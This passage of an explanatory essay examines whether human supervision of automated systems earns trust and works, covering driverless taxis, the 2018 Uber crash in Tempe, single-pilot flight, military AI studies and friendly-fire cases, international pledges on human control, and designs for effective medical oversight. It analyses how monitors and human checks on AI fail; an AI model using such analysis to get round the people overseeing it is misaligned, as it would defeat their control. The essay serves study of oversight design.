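People have similar doubts about driverless cars, which they can already ride in. *A Storm of Cybercabs* (Condon, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with driverless cars when Tesla launched a taxi without a steering wheel in Austin, Texas. The Harris Poll UK's *We'll Try Driverless Taxis Before We Trust Them* reports that people in Britain were consistently more likely to say they would use a driverless taxi than to say they were comfortable with one, but only 18 per cent of city dwellers said they were very likely to use one.

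A company that wants to reassure these people can put an operator in the car or in a control room. Pan, Stephens and colleagues (2025), in *A priori acceptance of automated rideshare services*, asked 580 people about both. People who trusted the safety operators or the driving system saw less risk in the service and were more inclined to use it. When the operator was on board, how easy the service seemed to use mattered a lot. When the operator was remote, other people's opinions and whether the necessary roads and communications were in place mattered more, which makes sense because a remote operator can do nothing without a connection.

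People who considered ordinary rideshares risky were more inclined to use the version with a remote operator, but not the one with an operator on board. Perhaps they worry about the stranger in the front seat. The analysis shows which attitudes are associated with the intention to use each version, not which version people prefer, so a company can't use it to decide where to put its operators.

Interviews with driverless taxi users support the idea that some passengers prefer to have no operator in the car. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) spoke to 18 users in China. The users valued the car as a semi-private space, and some felt safer without a driver because the car obeyed the law and couldn't argue with them. Others were anxious about having less control. All 18 were under 30 and had chosen to take a driverless taxi within the previous six months,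 so the study didn't include people who refuse to ride without a driver.

An operator on board can also reassure people in ways that have little to do with driving. In *Rider trust and the role of the operator in automated shuttles*, Carriero, Crabtree and colleagues (2020) studied a slow automated shuttle at the University of Utah. The operator spent more time talking with riders than on anything else, and tried to build their trust. Riders who experienced an emergency stop had a worse opinion of the trip and were more likely to think that an operator needed to step in.

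A shuttle that makes an emergency stop may have braked correctly for something it detected, and an operator who explains this can reassure passengers who thought it had malfunctioned. But a friendly operator can build just as much trust in a shuttle that brakes for no good reason. Talking to passengers also takes attention away from watching the road, and an operator responsible for both may do better at talking to passengers because that job is more visible.

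### Does experience replace the visible human?

By November 2025, Apollo Go, one of China's largest driverless taxi services, had provided 17 million rides, according to Deng and He. Many people are evidently willing to ride in a car without a driver. The low price, recommendations from friends and curiosity drew in most of the users they interviewed, which suggests that people don't need to decide whether they trust a driverless taxi before their first ride.

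The first ride seems to increase trust. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploration of Users’ Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, took 30 people on a 40-minute trip through Guangzhou in a commercial taxi with nobody at the wheel. None had been in an autonomous vehicle before. Their trust rose by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale (margin of error 0.34 to 1.13). Men also became more willing to use and pay for the service. There was no clear increase among women, but only ten took part.

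Two features of the study make the rise hard to interpret. Four of the six questions changed between the surveys, from what participants expected of autonomous vehicles to what they had just experienced. Someone could have felt safe on this trip without trusting the next one any more than before. Two experimenters also rode with participants throughout. They couldn't drive the car, but their calm presence may have reassured participants, so the study can't show how people feel when they ride alone.

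In a second study by the same team, *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 30 first-time riders thought aloud on a similar trip and rated their trust every two minutes. Trust rose steadily for 11 of them, fell steadily for one, stayed constant for two and went up and down for the other 16. Cautious, smooth driving raised it, as did a screen that showed the motorcycles and pedestrians the car had detected. Puzzling lane changes and a failure to slow down on a hill lowered it. One rider became wary when the traffic got complicated and started watching the screen again.

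These are reasonable things to notice, but they reveal more about ordinary driving than about emergencies. A car can drive smoothly for 40 minutes and still fail to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual place. By the rule for rare events given earlier, a passenger who has taken 100 safe rides can rule out only crash rates above about 3 in 100 rides, and even that rate would be far too high for a taxi. Passengers therefore need other people's records to judge the risk of a serious crash.

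Larger surveys of riders show the same pattern as the small studies. In research by the consumer-survey company J.D. Power, reported by F&I Magazine, 47 per cent of driverless taxi riders gained trust and 2 per cent lost it. Most of the riders had tried the service for its novelty, so they were probably more open-minded than people who hadn't tried it.

Experience can probably replace a visible human in making passengers comfortable on everyday rides, but it's less clear that it can in emergencies. Deng and He interviewed only people who had already used a driverless taxi, and one of the main problems these riders described was being unsure what to do in an emergency. A company could test whether an operator still matters to experienced riders by randomly assigning some of them an operator for several weeks and comparing how often those with and without one came back.

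### How monitoring failed in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's sensors and cameras:

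| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
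| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system detected her in good time but never identified that she was crossing. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it discarded her past positions every time it changed her classification. It therefore treated her each time as a new object that was standing still or moving along the next lane.

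An attentive person could have prevented the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and from then on the pedestrian was where a driver would normally look. The NTSB calculated that the operator could have stopped in time by braking hard within the next 1.9 seconds. She probably had more than two and a half seconds to start braking, because the car needed about 21 metres to stop with the braking force that police measured. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car would take to stop from the time left before impact, but a braking car covers less ground in that time than one at full speed. When the operator looked up, about one second before impact, the car was already too close to stop.

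Uber had designed the one-second delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms and to let the operator take control. But the designers were relying on the operator when she had the least time to act. The system gave no alert when the delay began, and if a collision was unavoidable by the end of it, the system would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

Uber had also removed other protections. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements and found that, with its braking on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfectly working sensors, so these results are probably a little optimistic. About five months before the crash, Uber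 had also gone from two operators per car to one, leaving one person to both watch the road and log events on a tablet.

The operator was experienced and not overtired. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and had received a reward for her performance a few months earlier. On this trip she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down at the centre console, and records show that her phone was streaming a television show. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and passed without incident on the same road, about 23 minutes before the crash.

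The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the poor monitoring that tends to develop when a system rarely fails. Streaming television at work was against the rules, but complacency could also explain why she did it. Few people would watch a show while driving an ordinary car, and Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. The NTSB also blamed the company, which had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings.

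The Tempe case shows that even an experienced operator in the driver's seat can provide almost no protection for long stretches without a passenger or the employer noticing. One crash can't show how often operators fail, and accident records make human supervision look worse than it is because they leave out the crashes that operators prevent.

### What a second pilot adds

Pilots have more support than the Tempe operator did, including a colleague who can notice when they stop paying attention. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during long cruises while the other flies. In 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began studying whether this would be as safe as having both at the controls. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports the agency's conclusion that an equal level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated"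 with current cockpits.

Aviation regulators put the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a protection, and nobody has met it yet for such flights. That doesn't show that the flights would be more dangerous by any known amount. EASA said that further research and new cockpit technology were needed before anyone could explore whether the idea was feasible.

EASA listed five concerns about leaving one pilot alone at the controls. The pilot could become incapacitated without anyone knowing, could get drowsy, has nobody to cross-check decisions, and has to leave the controls to use the toilet. A colleague woken in an emergency would also be groggy at first, which researchers call sleep inertia. Only the lack of cross-checking is directly about catching errors, while the other concerns are mostly about making sure that somebody is awake and able to fly.

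This fits the experiments on shared checking, in which pairs caught no more autopilot failures than people working alone. A second pilot may help little in monitoring automation but still be very valuable as a replacement for the first. The focus-group passengers were also worrying about the right things, since the regulator's list covers the heart attacks, tiredness and lack of "sense checking" that they raised without any aviation training.

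Fully single-pilot flights, with no second pilot even asleep on board, would need a substitute for each of these functions. A pilot on the ground, as the passengers suggested, might provide some of them if the connection holds. A ground pilot might have minutes to understand a problem that arises mid-cruise, whereas a remote operator of a car would rarely have that long.

### What remote staff can do

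A car can evidently have a good safety record without a human driver, who might fall asleep or look at a phone. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared the taxis' crashes over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 with estimates for human drivers in the same places. The taxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving suspected serious injuries or deaths.

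This doesn't settle whether the same taxi would be even safer with an operator on board. To find out, researchers would have to compare identical software on the same roads with and without one. As with other kinds of supervision, better software leaves fewer errors for the operator to catch, but the operator can still make new ones. Interventions also carry risks of their own. In one of the incidents in Uber's records, an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, though that may well have been the better outcome.

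Crash rates also measure the whole service, including where and when the company lets its cars drive and any help they get from remote staff. Those staff may drive the car, steering and braking over a network connection, or they may only assist it by responding to its requests for information or suggesting a route while it keeps driving itself. Waymo says its remote staff assist the cars in this second way. For example, they might tell a car that has stopped at a blocked road which way to go around.

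The Tempe timings show why neither kind is much use in a sudden emergency. The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Suppose a remote driver is already watching that car, sees the video 0.2 seconds late, takes one second to react and sends a command that arrives 0.1 seconds later. The brakes come on after 1.3 seconds, which is 0.1 seconds after the car hits the pedestrian. A remote driver who has to be called to the screen first would take even longer, so the car has to do its own emergency braking.

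Remote assistance works best when the car can stop safely and wait. A human is then really in the loop, because the car doesn't move until somebody answers. But this protects people only if the car detects that it needs help. The Uber system could not have requested help with the pedestrian in time, because until the last 1.5 seconds it predicted that she would stay out of its way. An assistant can also give a wrong answer, for example by approving a route without seeing a cyclist outside the camera's view.

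Waiting also causes problems when many cars need help at once. If 100 taxis each ask one question an hour, and each question takes a minute to answer, two assistants can just about keep up. But if a power cut turns off the traffic lights and all 100 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits 50 minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction. A company's usual ratio of staff to cars is therefore a poor guide to how quickly passengers will get help during a surge in requests.

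Passengers may not know which kind of help they are getting. The focus groups imagined somebody on the ground who could override everything, and a taxi passenger told that "a human is monitoring your ride" could easily imagine the same. That person may be handling requests from dozens of cars and be unable to brake any of them. They can still help a passenger who falls ill by calling an ambulance and getting the car to stop where the crew can reach it.

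## Does human control make military AI more trusted and better used?

Soldiers mostly have to use the systems their armed forces buy, even if they distrust them, although officers can often decide how far to rely on them. Senior American officers trust military AI more when a person shares control of it, and the American public seems to as well. It's harder to say whether the people in control use the AI well. Crews have killed people both by rejecting a system's correct output and by trusting incorrect output.

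### What senior officers trust

In October 2023, Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges. It was a conjoint experiment, like the one on visas and parking permits. The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong enemy. Each officer read nine randomly varied descriptions of the technology and what came of using it, and rated their trust each time from "strong distrust" to "strong trust". Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1:

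| Change in the description | Effect on trust | Average trust after the change |
|---|---|---|
| AI is fully autonomous, instead of sharing control with a human | −0.09 | 0.59 |
| Precision is maximum, instead of moderate | +0.11 | 0.70 |
| International rules govern the AI, instead of no rules | +0.09 | 0.67 |
| AI gathers intelligence, instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 | 0.68 |
| Civilian deaths are at the highest level, instead of the lowest | −0.31 | 0.47 |

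Officers' average trust was 0.68 when a human and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous, which is still slightly above neutral. The difference is about a third of a point on the original five-point scale. If the effects of control and precision add up, officers would trust a fully autonomous system with maximum precision about as much as a moderately precise one under shared control.

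Precision therefore mattered only a little more than human control to the officers, whereas accuracy mattered more than four times as much as human involvement to the UK residents who compared visa systems. But the size of such effects depends on the range of systems people are shown. The visa systems ranged from 80 to 99 per cent accuracy, while even the least precise military system was "moderately" precise. Officers might have cared much more about precision if some of the systems had been very imprecise.

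More human control didn't always increase trust. Officers also trusted AI less when a person operated it manually than when the person and the AI shared control, perhaps because they saw little point in an AI that somebody has to work by hand.

Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.12 when the AI carried out strikes. One officer wanted precision above 95 per cent for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". This officer seems to have valued a human partly as someone to answer for the result, though very high precision could partly make up for not having one. Rules may reassure officers similarly. Lushenko suggests political approval could help shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong. Officers trusted AI about equally under American and international rules.

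Lushenko presents the results as evidence about leaders' strategic decisions. But the descriptions put the technology on a ground, air or space platform and gave it a purpose such as strikes or relaying communications, so officers were probably thinking more about weapons and sensors than about software that advises a general. Lushenko argues that the same attitudes apply at every level of war, but accepts that other researchers may want to test this.

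The officers also knew how each scenario ended, and the number of civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on their trust. But a commander has to decide whether to rely on an AI before anyone knows how many civilians it will kill. Features known in advance, such as who controls the AI, may matter more in that decision than they did in the study.

### What the public accepts

Members of the public have given broadly similar answers. In a 2023 US survey experiment by Kreps and colleagues, summarised by Lushenko, people supported military AI more when it was more accurate and when the machine had less control. Unlike the officers, they didn't care how it was regulated. Officers may care more because they could face legal consequences for using it.

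Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka found that Americans' support for weapons with no human control depended mostly on how prone the weapons were to error, and that misidentifying targets reduced support most. In an earlier study by Horowitz, support for such weapons rose when they would protect soldiers. Much of the opposition to autonomous weapons is therefore conditional, like that of passengers who oppose pilotless aircraft but would board one with a better safety record.

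Human control from a distance may not be enough to earn soldiers' trust. Macdonald and Schneider found in 2019 that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire. A drone already has a human pilot, who may be thousands of miles away, so these soldiers evidently wanted someone on the scene as well as in control.

If people want a human in control because they fear a machine will misidentify targets, human control should reassure them only if humans notice those mistakes.

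### Identifying aircraft with an AI's advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. The cadets had to identify aircraft in pictures as friendly or enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice pictures with feedback, they judged ten more, with either ten or seven seconds for each. They gave a first answer, usually received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

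The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task. These people came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults, and the researchers kept only those who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The main results come from the five easier pictures, in which people could see enough to check the AI's advice for themselves:

| | Cadets | Public |
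|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice ("automation bias") | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Didn't switch when the AI was right ("algorithm aversion") | 44.4% | 45.1% |

There is fairly good evidence that the cadets resisted bad advice better than the public did. The results don't establish that both groups rejected a great deal of good advice, though they seem to at first.

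The problem is the denominator of these percentages. The 236 cadets judged 1,180 easier pictures in total and had AI advice on about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 519. The published rates are based on 516 cases, so they must include nearly every picture with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed with the cadet. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy", got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as averse to algorithms.

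The AI was right about half the time, so the aversion rate could not exceed about 50 per cent. If cadets' first answers were right as often as in practice, nearly nine in ten of the "averse" decisions came from cadets who already had the right answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. But these figures can't support their conclusion that people were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

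The automation bias figures have the same denominator, which makes both look too low. The researchers also counted only the cases in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores. On that basis, they estimate that cadets followed the AI 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. Even these estimates may understate the cadets' advantage, because when there are two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only someone who was right to begin with, and the cadets were probably right more often.

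However, the public's practice score was barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so some of what the study counts as automation bias was probably sensible. The adjustment for practice scores should correct for part of this, though five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill.

An AI that is right half the time is no better than chance at telling friend from enemy, so a cadet who could do the task lost little by ignoring it. The experiment therefore shows that cadets can resist bad advice, but not that they would make good use of an accurate AI, which an army would presumably try to buy.

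In one sign of discernment, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they read that testing was still under way. The public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. In this experiment, the description had nothing to do with whether the advice was right, but outside a laboratory, relying on such a description would be reasonable.

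Neither group clearly treated the AI differently from the human analyst. The behavior the researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to take advice.

### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and West Point's teaching about AI probably explain why the cadets did better, though they say they can't prove it. The two groups also differed in many other ways. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, by which time ChatGPT had made AI's mistakes familiar to millions of people. The cadets were 72 per cent male and all attended one American academy, whereas the public sample was 43 per cent male and international. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, which earned them a tiny amount of course credit, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest.

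The researchers argue that the three-year gap matters little because recognising aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That's true of the first answer, but knowing about technology may affect how people respond to the words "AI algorithm".

The cadets knew more about AI, but people's scores for AI knowledge and experience didn't predict whether they followed wrong advice. This is some evidence against AI teaching as the explanation. Practice at making decisions under pressure could still have helped, or West Point may admit people who are already good at this kind of task. An army could find out whether the training helps by randomly assigning some cadets to receive it before the test and the rest afterwards.

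The experiment also didn't test failures to mention a threat, the kind of error that experienced radiologists found hardest to catch. Every warning and mistake came as advice, so nobody had to notice an enemy aircraft that the AI had missed.

### Rejecting a right answer and believing a wrong one

In July 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The system's records showed the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending. The ship had been fighting Iranian gunboats, so the crew had reason to expect an attack.

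American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles made the opposite mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait as an incoming missile, and the battery shot it down, killing both men on board. On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned in training to trust the software.

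The Vincennes crew overrode a correct output, and the Patriot crews failed to catch an incorrect one. Telling crews to trust their systems more would make the first mistake rarer and the second more common. A general warning about automation bias would do the reverse. Crews can reduce both mistakes only by getting better at telling when the system is wrong, which is difficult when they have perhaps a minute to decide and believe they are about to be attacked.

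All three engagements ended with a missile launch, which suggests another possible rule of firing only if the crew and the system independently see a threat. Suppose each mistakes 5 in 100 harmless aircraft for attackers and recognises 90 in 100 real attacks. If their errors are unrelated, they would agree to fire on only one harmless aircraft in 400. But they would also fail to respond to 19 real attacks in 100, instead of the 10 that either would miss alone. A navy might accept that in a crowded civilian air corridor but not in a major war. The rule also requires the crew to have its own information, since people who see only what the system displays can't judge independently.

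These cases, like the Tempe crash, can't establish whether human control saves lives on balance, but they show that a human in control can fail in either direction.

Crews would probably make fewer mistakes with more time, but armed forces adopt AI largely to save time. The American military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources to help identify targets. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes, down from hours or days. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Many of the 2,000 were doing support work that software can safely take over. But if the 20 now review the same number of targets, each person has far more to check.

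The most important human decision may also come before anyone sees a target. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that helped generate targets in Gaza, said that operators had only seconds to approve each strike. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept. If commanders have already accepted too much, a careful operator can do little about it.

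### What governments have promised

Governments have repeatedly committed themselves to human control of military AI, but in vague terms. Diplomats talk about "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgement". Lushenko notes that people often use the two phrases interchangeably, that it isn't clear how to measure either, and that countries don't agree on them. Britain's Ministry of Defence has written that meaningful human control must always "be considered", which is weaker than always requiring it.

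Some commitments do address how people use AI. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed an American-led political declaration on military AI by October 2024. It urges them to teach personnel what their systems can and can't do, and to reduce the risk of automation bias. A draft text from a United Nations expert group in May 2025 also called for measures against automation bias. The passages that Kahn and colleagues quote don't mention the opposite error, made aboard the Vincennes, although teaching people what their systems do well might reduce it too.

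A narrow definition can also remove most of what a commitment covers. China says it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but according to Breaking Defense, a defence news site, it counts only weapons that "do not have any human oversight and cannot be terminated". By that definition, a weapon that picks its own targets isn't autonomous if somebody can switch it off, as they can with nearly every system an army would want to build.

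Governments have been most specific about nuclear weapons. In September 2024, a summit in Seoul adopted a document saying that humans must keep control of all actions concerning the use of these weapons. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) notes that the document wasn't legally binding and that China didn't sign it. Two months later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle. Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* quotes a written White House statement affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

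Progress since then has been uneven. The United States and China both declined to join the declaration at a later summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. In May 2026, the think tank CNAS (2026) urged President Trump to reaffirm the nuclear commitment and have experts from both countries work out the details. That September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

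Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two other versions from the same interview: that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

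The first promise covers every military decision, down to a single drone choosing a target. The others cover only "major" actions, and Bessent didn't say what makes an action major. Being "involved" is also weaker than being in control, because a person can be involved without having the time, information or authority to say no.

The Chinese government's official account was even vaguer. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes its one line on the AI talks, which says the technology should be "always under human control" and mentions AI's security risks, but not military decisions. Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the military agreement Bessent described will work.

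As Bessent described it, the 2026 understanding is broader than the 2024 one, but its terms are less clear. The last of his three versions would allow a general to approve the start of an offensive and then let machines choose every target.

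## How can the human role be designed so that the reassurance is deserved?

A government can keep a promise to have a human "involved" in an offensive without giving anyone a chance to stop a mistaken strike. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that governments make similarly empty promises about civilian algorithms. He examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents from around the world. Some restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine, some stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

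Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect of them. For example, police in London who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct about three times as often as they were. Green argues that the promise of oversight makes this worse by persuading officials and the public to accept algorithms they would otherwise question. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, on the understanding that judges would use their own discretion. It then upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score, in which case the score didn't improve the sentence either.

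The supervisor may also take the blame when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detectives hadn't chosen the system, though more careful work might well have avoided the arrest.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the same pattern in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off the backup pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, when the reactor was actually losing coolant. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so they had to judge by a tank that stayed full throughout. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but news coverage focused on their error and said much less about the control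 room.

Green's evidence doesn't show that supervision always fails. The child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many faulty scores, as Green acknowledges. Nor does Green want to remove people from these decisions. The proposal is that an agency must publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval, before it adopts an algorithm. (Better oversight wouldn't satisfy people who object to what a system is for. Someone who thinks police should never use facial recognition won't be won over by a lower error rate.)

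### What a supervisor needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a supervisor must meet to reduce risk. The table applies them to a doctor at BetterTogether who approves DocBot's treatment plans:

| Condition | What the doctor needs | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | A way to stop or change a plan before treatment starts | The pharmacy sends out the first dose before the review |
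| Enough information | The patient's record, and knowledge of DocBot's usual mistakes | The screen shows only the plan and an "approve" button |
| Control over their own attention | Enough time and rest to think about each plan | The plan is the hundredth of a night shift |
| Suitable motives | A real wish to find mistakes | The hospital pays a bonus for plans approved per hour |

The doctor needs all four. A rested, well-informed doctor who wants to protect patients still can't help if the drug has already gone out.

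Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. A supervisor who lacks any of them is ineffective and does not deserve blame. A hospital that wants to hold its doctors responsible therefore has to give them what they need to do the job.

The conditions deliberately don't specify how much information or time is enough, since this depends on the task. They are therefore more useful for finding what is missing than for proving that a supervisor is good. Gaube and colleagues make the search more precise by asking whether information is available, whether the supervisor notices it and whether they interpret it correctly. Suppose DocBot prescribes a drug to which the patient is allergic. The allergy may be missing from the record, or the doctor may overlook it on the third screen, or may see it and assume that DocBot has already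 accounted for it. A better display would help only with the second problem.

It is also easy to weaken supervisors' motivation by accident. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who have to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand to avoid the report. But Green lists written justifications for overrides among the measures worth testing, since they could discourage careless ones. A hospital could also ask for reasons for some approvals, so that approving isn't always the easier choice. Naming a second supervisor isn't a reliable fix. Gaube and colleagues worked through the case of a hiring system with two official overseers and found a risk that each would leave the job to the other.

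### Judging before seeing the AI's plan

One way to protect a doctor's judgement is to hide DocBot's plan until the doctor has written their own. Both Green and Sterz et al. consider this promising, but the evidence is mixed. In the Spanish experiments on criminal cases, most of the benefit disappeared once people saw the AI's rating.

*From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which clinicians used a language model customised to work with them on diagnoses. Those who got the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 percentage points higher than clinicians with conventional resources, and those who got it second scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be chance. These were overall scores, so clinicians who judged the case before seeing the AI's opinion might still have been better at catching its mistakes.

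Doctors can still think for themselves after seeing an AI's answer. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Some saw a single recommendation from an AI. Others saw several options to consider or avoid, which the researchers expected to leave more room for independent judgement.

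| Advice | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation alone, and significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid. They also did better than physicians with no advice, but that difference could be due to chance. They were about as likely to adopt a poor recommendation as a good one. But when they didn't adopt a poor recommendation, they often chose a treatment close to it, and those choices were optimal far more often than choices further away. A few participants wrote that the AI had made them reconsider the case, and one said it made them "spend more time thinking about the patient".

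The experiment used written cases, and a panel of five experts decided which treatments were optimal. Still, its results are evidence against the assumption that the vaguest advice best protects a doctor's judgement.

Judging first also takes longer, so a doctor who writes a full plan for every patient saves little time by using DocBot. Sterz and colleagues note that people are less willing to accept a system that forces them to think first. A hospital could have doctors judge first on a random tenth of cases, which would take less time and keep them in practice.

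### Sending only uncertain cases to a person

Another way to save a doctor's attention is to have the doctor review only the plans DocBot is unsure about. The *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a similar proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, to let AI read the cases it is confident about and give doctors the rest. In a study by his team, an AI beat 78 per cent of 227 radiologists on one measure of accuracy, yet giving radiologists its advice didn't make them more accurate on average. The advice helped most when the AI was confident and the doctor wasn't.

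Sterz and colleagues describe a related method in which the AI produces a set of possible answers, designed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, say 95 per cent. The system acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. For certain tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from such a set. At 95 per cent, though, the right answer could still be missing from up to one set in 20.

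A rough calculation shows when this kind of sorting helps. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 plans are wrong, and that doctors who skim all 1,000 catch 40 of the wrong ones. Now suppose DocBot marks 300 plans as uncertain, including 70 of the wrong ones, and the doctors read only those. They have more than three times as long for each plan, and if they catch 70 per cent of the wrong plans in that group, they catch 49. Their overrides are also more likely to do more good than harm. Across all 1,000 plans, there are nine right plans for every wrong one, so doctors would have to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong plan as a right one for the overrides to help overall. Among the marked plans, they would have to be only about 3.3 times as likely.

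The gain depends on how many of the wrong plans are among those DocBot is uncertain about. If the 300 included only 50 of the wrong ones, the doctors would catch 35, fewer than if they skimmed every plan. An AI's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it signals its mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39 per cent of the first system's outputs and 30 per cent of the second's, presumably because the second was better at signalling its mistakes.

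Even in the good case, nobody sees 30 of the wrong plans. The statement "a doctor reviews our AI's plans" would be untrue for the 700 patients whose plans go through unread. Under the GDPR, their plans would probably count as solely automated decisions, like AutoMedica's.

### Limiting the caseload

A hospital that wants a doctor to read every plan can limit how many each doctor reviews. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what can happen without such a limit. Its 12 participants, who had backgrounds in psychology or computer science, oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Each had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses.

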